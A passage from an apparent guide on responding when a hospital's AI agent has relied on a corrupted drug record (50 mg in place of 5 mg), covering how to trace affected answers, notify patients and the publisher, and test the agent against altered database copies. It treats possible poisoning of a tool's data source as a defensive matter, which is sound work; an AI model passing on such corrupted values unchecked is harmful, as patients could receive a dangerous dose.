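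Staff should then find the affected answers. The version history shows when the dose changed, and the saved returns show which runs received the false version. Staff should also trace the value through later steps, because a calculator or another agent may have used it even if the figure 50 doesn't appear in the final answer. They should include runs in which the agent gave a warning, because the user may have used the dose anyway.

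Good record-keeping makes this search much shorter. In the earlier example, the hospital's agent answered 10,000 questions a year, 20 of them about this drug. If the drug's record was false for three months, it would have affected about five answers. If the hospital had not saved what its tools returned, or didn't know which records were false, it might have to review all 2,500 answers from that period.

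The hospital should notify the affected users as soon as it has their names, without waiting to learn whether the cause was an attack or a typing error. It should start with cases where a patient may already have received the drug. In each message, the hospital should identify the patient, give the false dose and the correct one, and ask the clinician to check what the patient took. It should also tell the publisher, because other hospitals may use the same record.

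Before the database returns to service, someone should compare the corrected record and a sample of the others with a source that the publisher doesn't control. The hospital should then ask the agent the same drug question twice, using a test copy of the database that returns 5 mg once and 50 mg once. The test should also include other drugs and smaller errors, because a rule that blocks only this record wouldn't protect the agent from other corrupted records.
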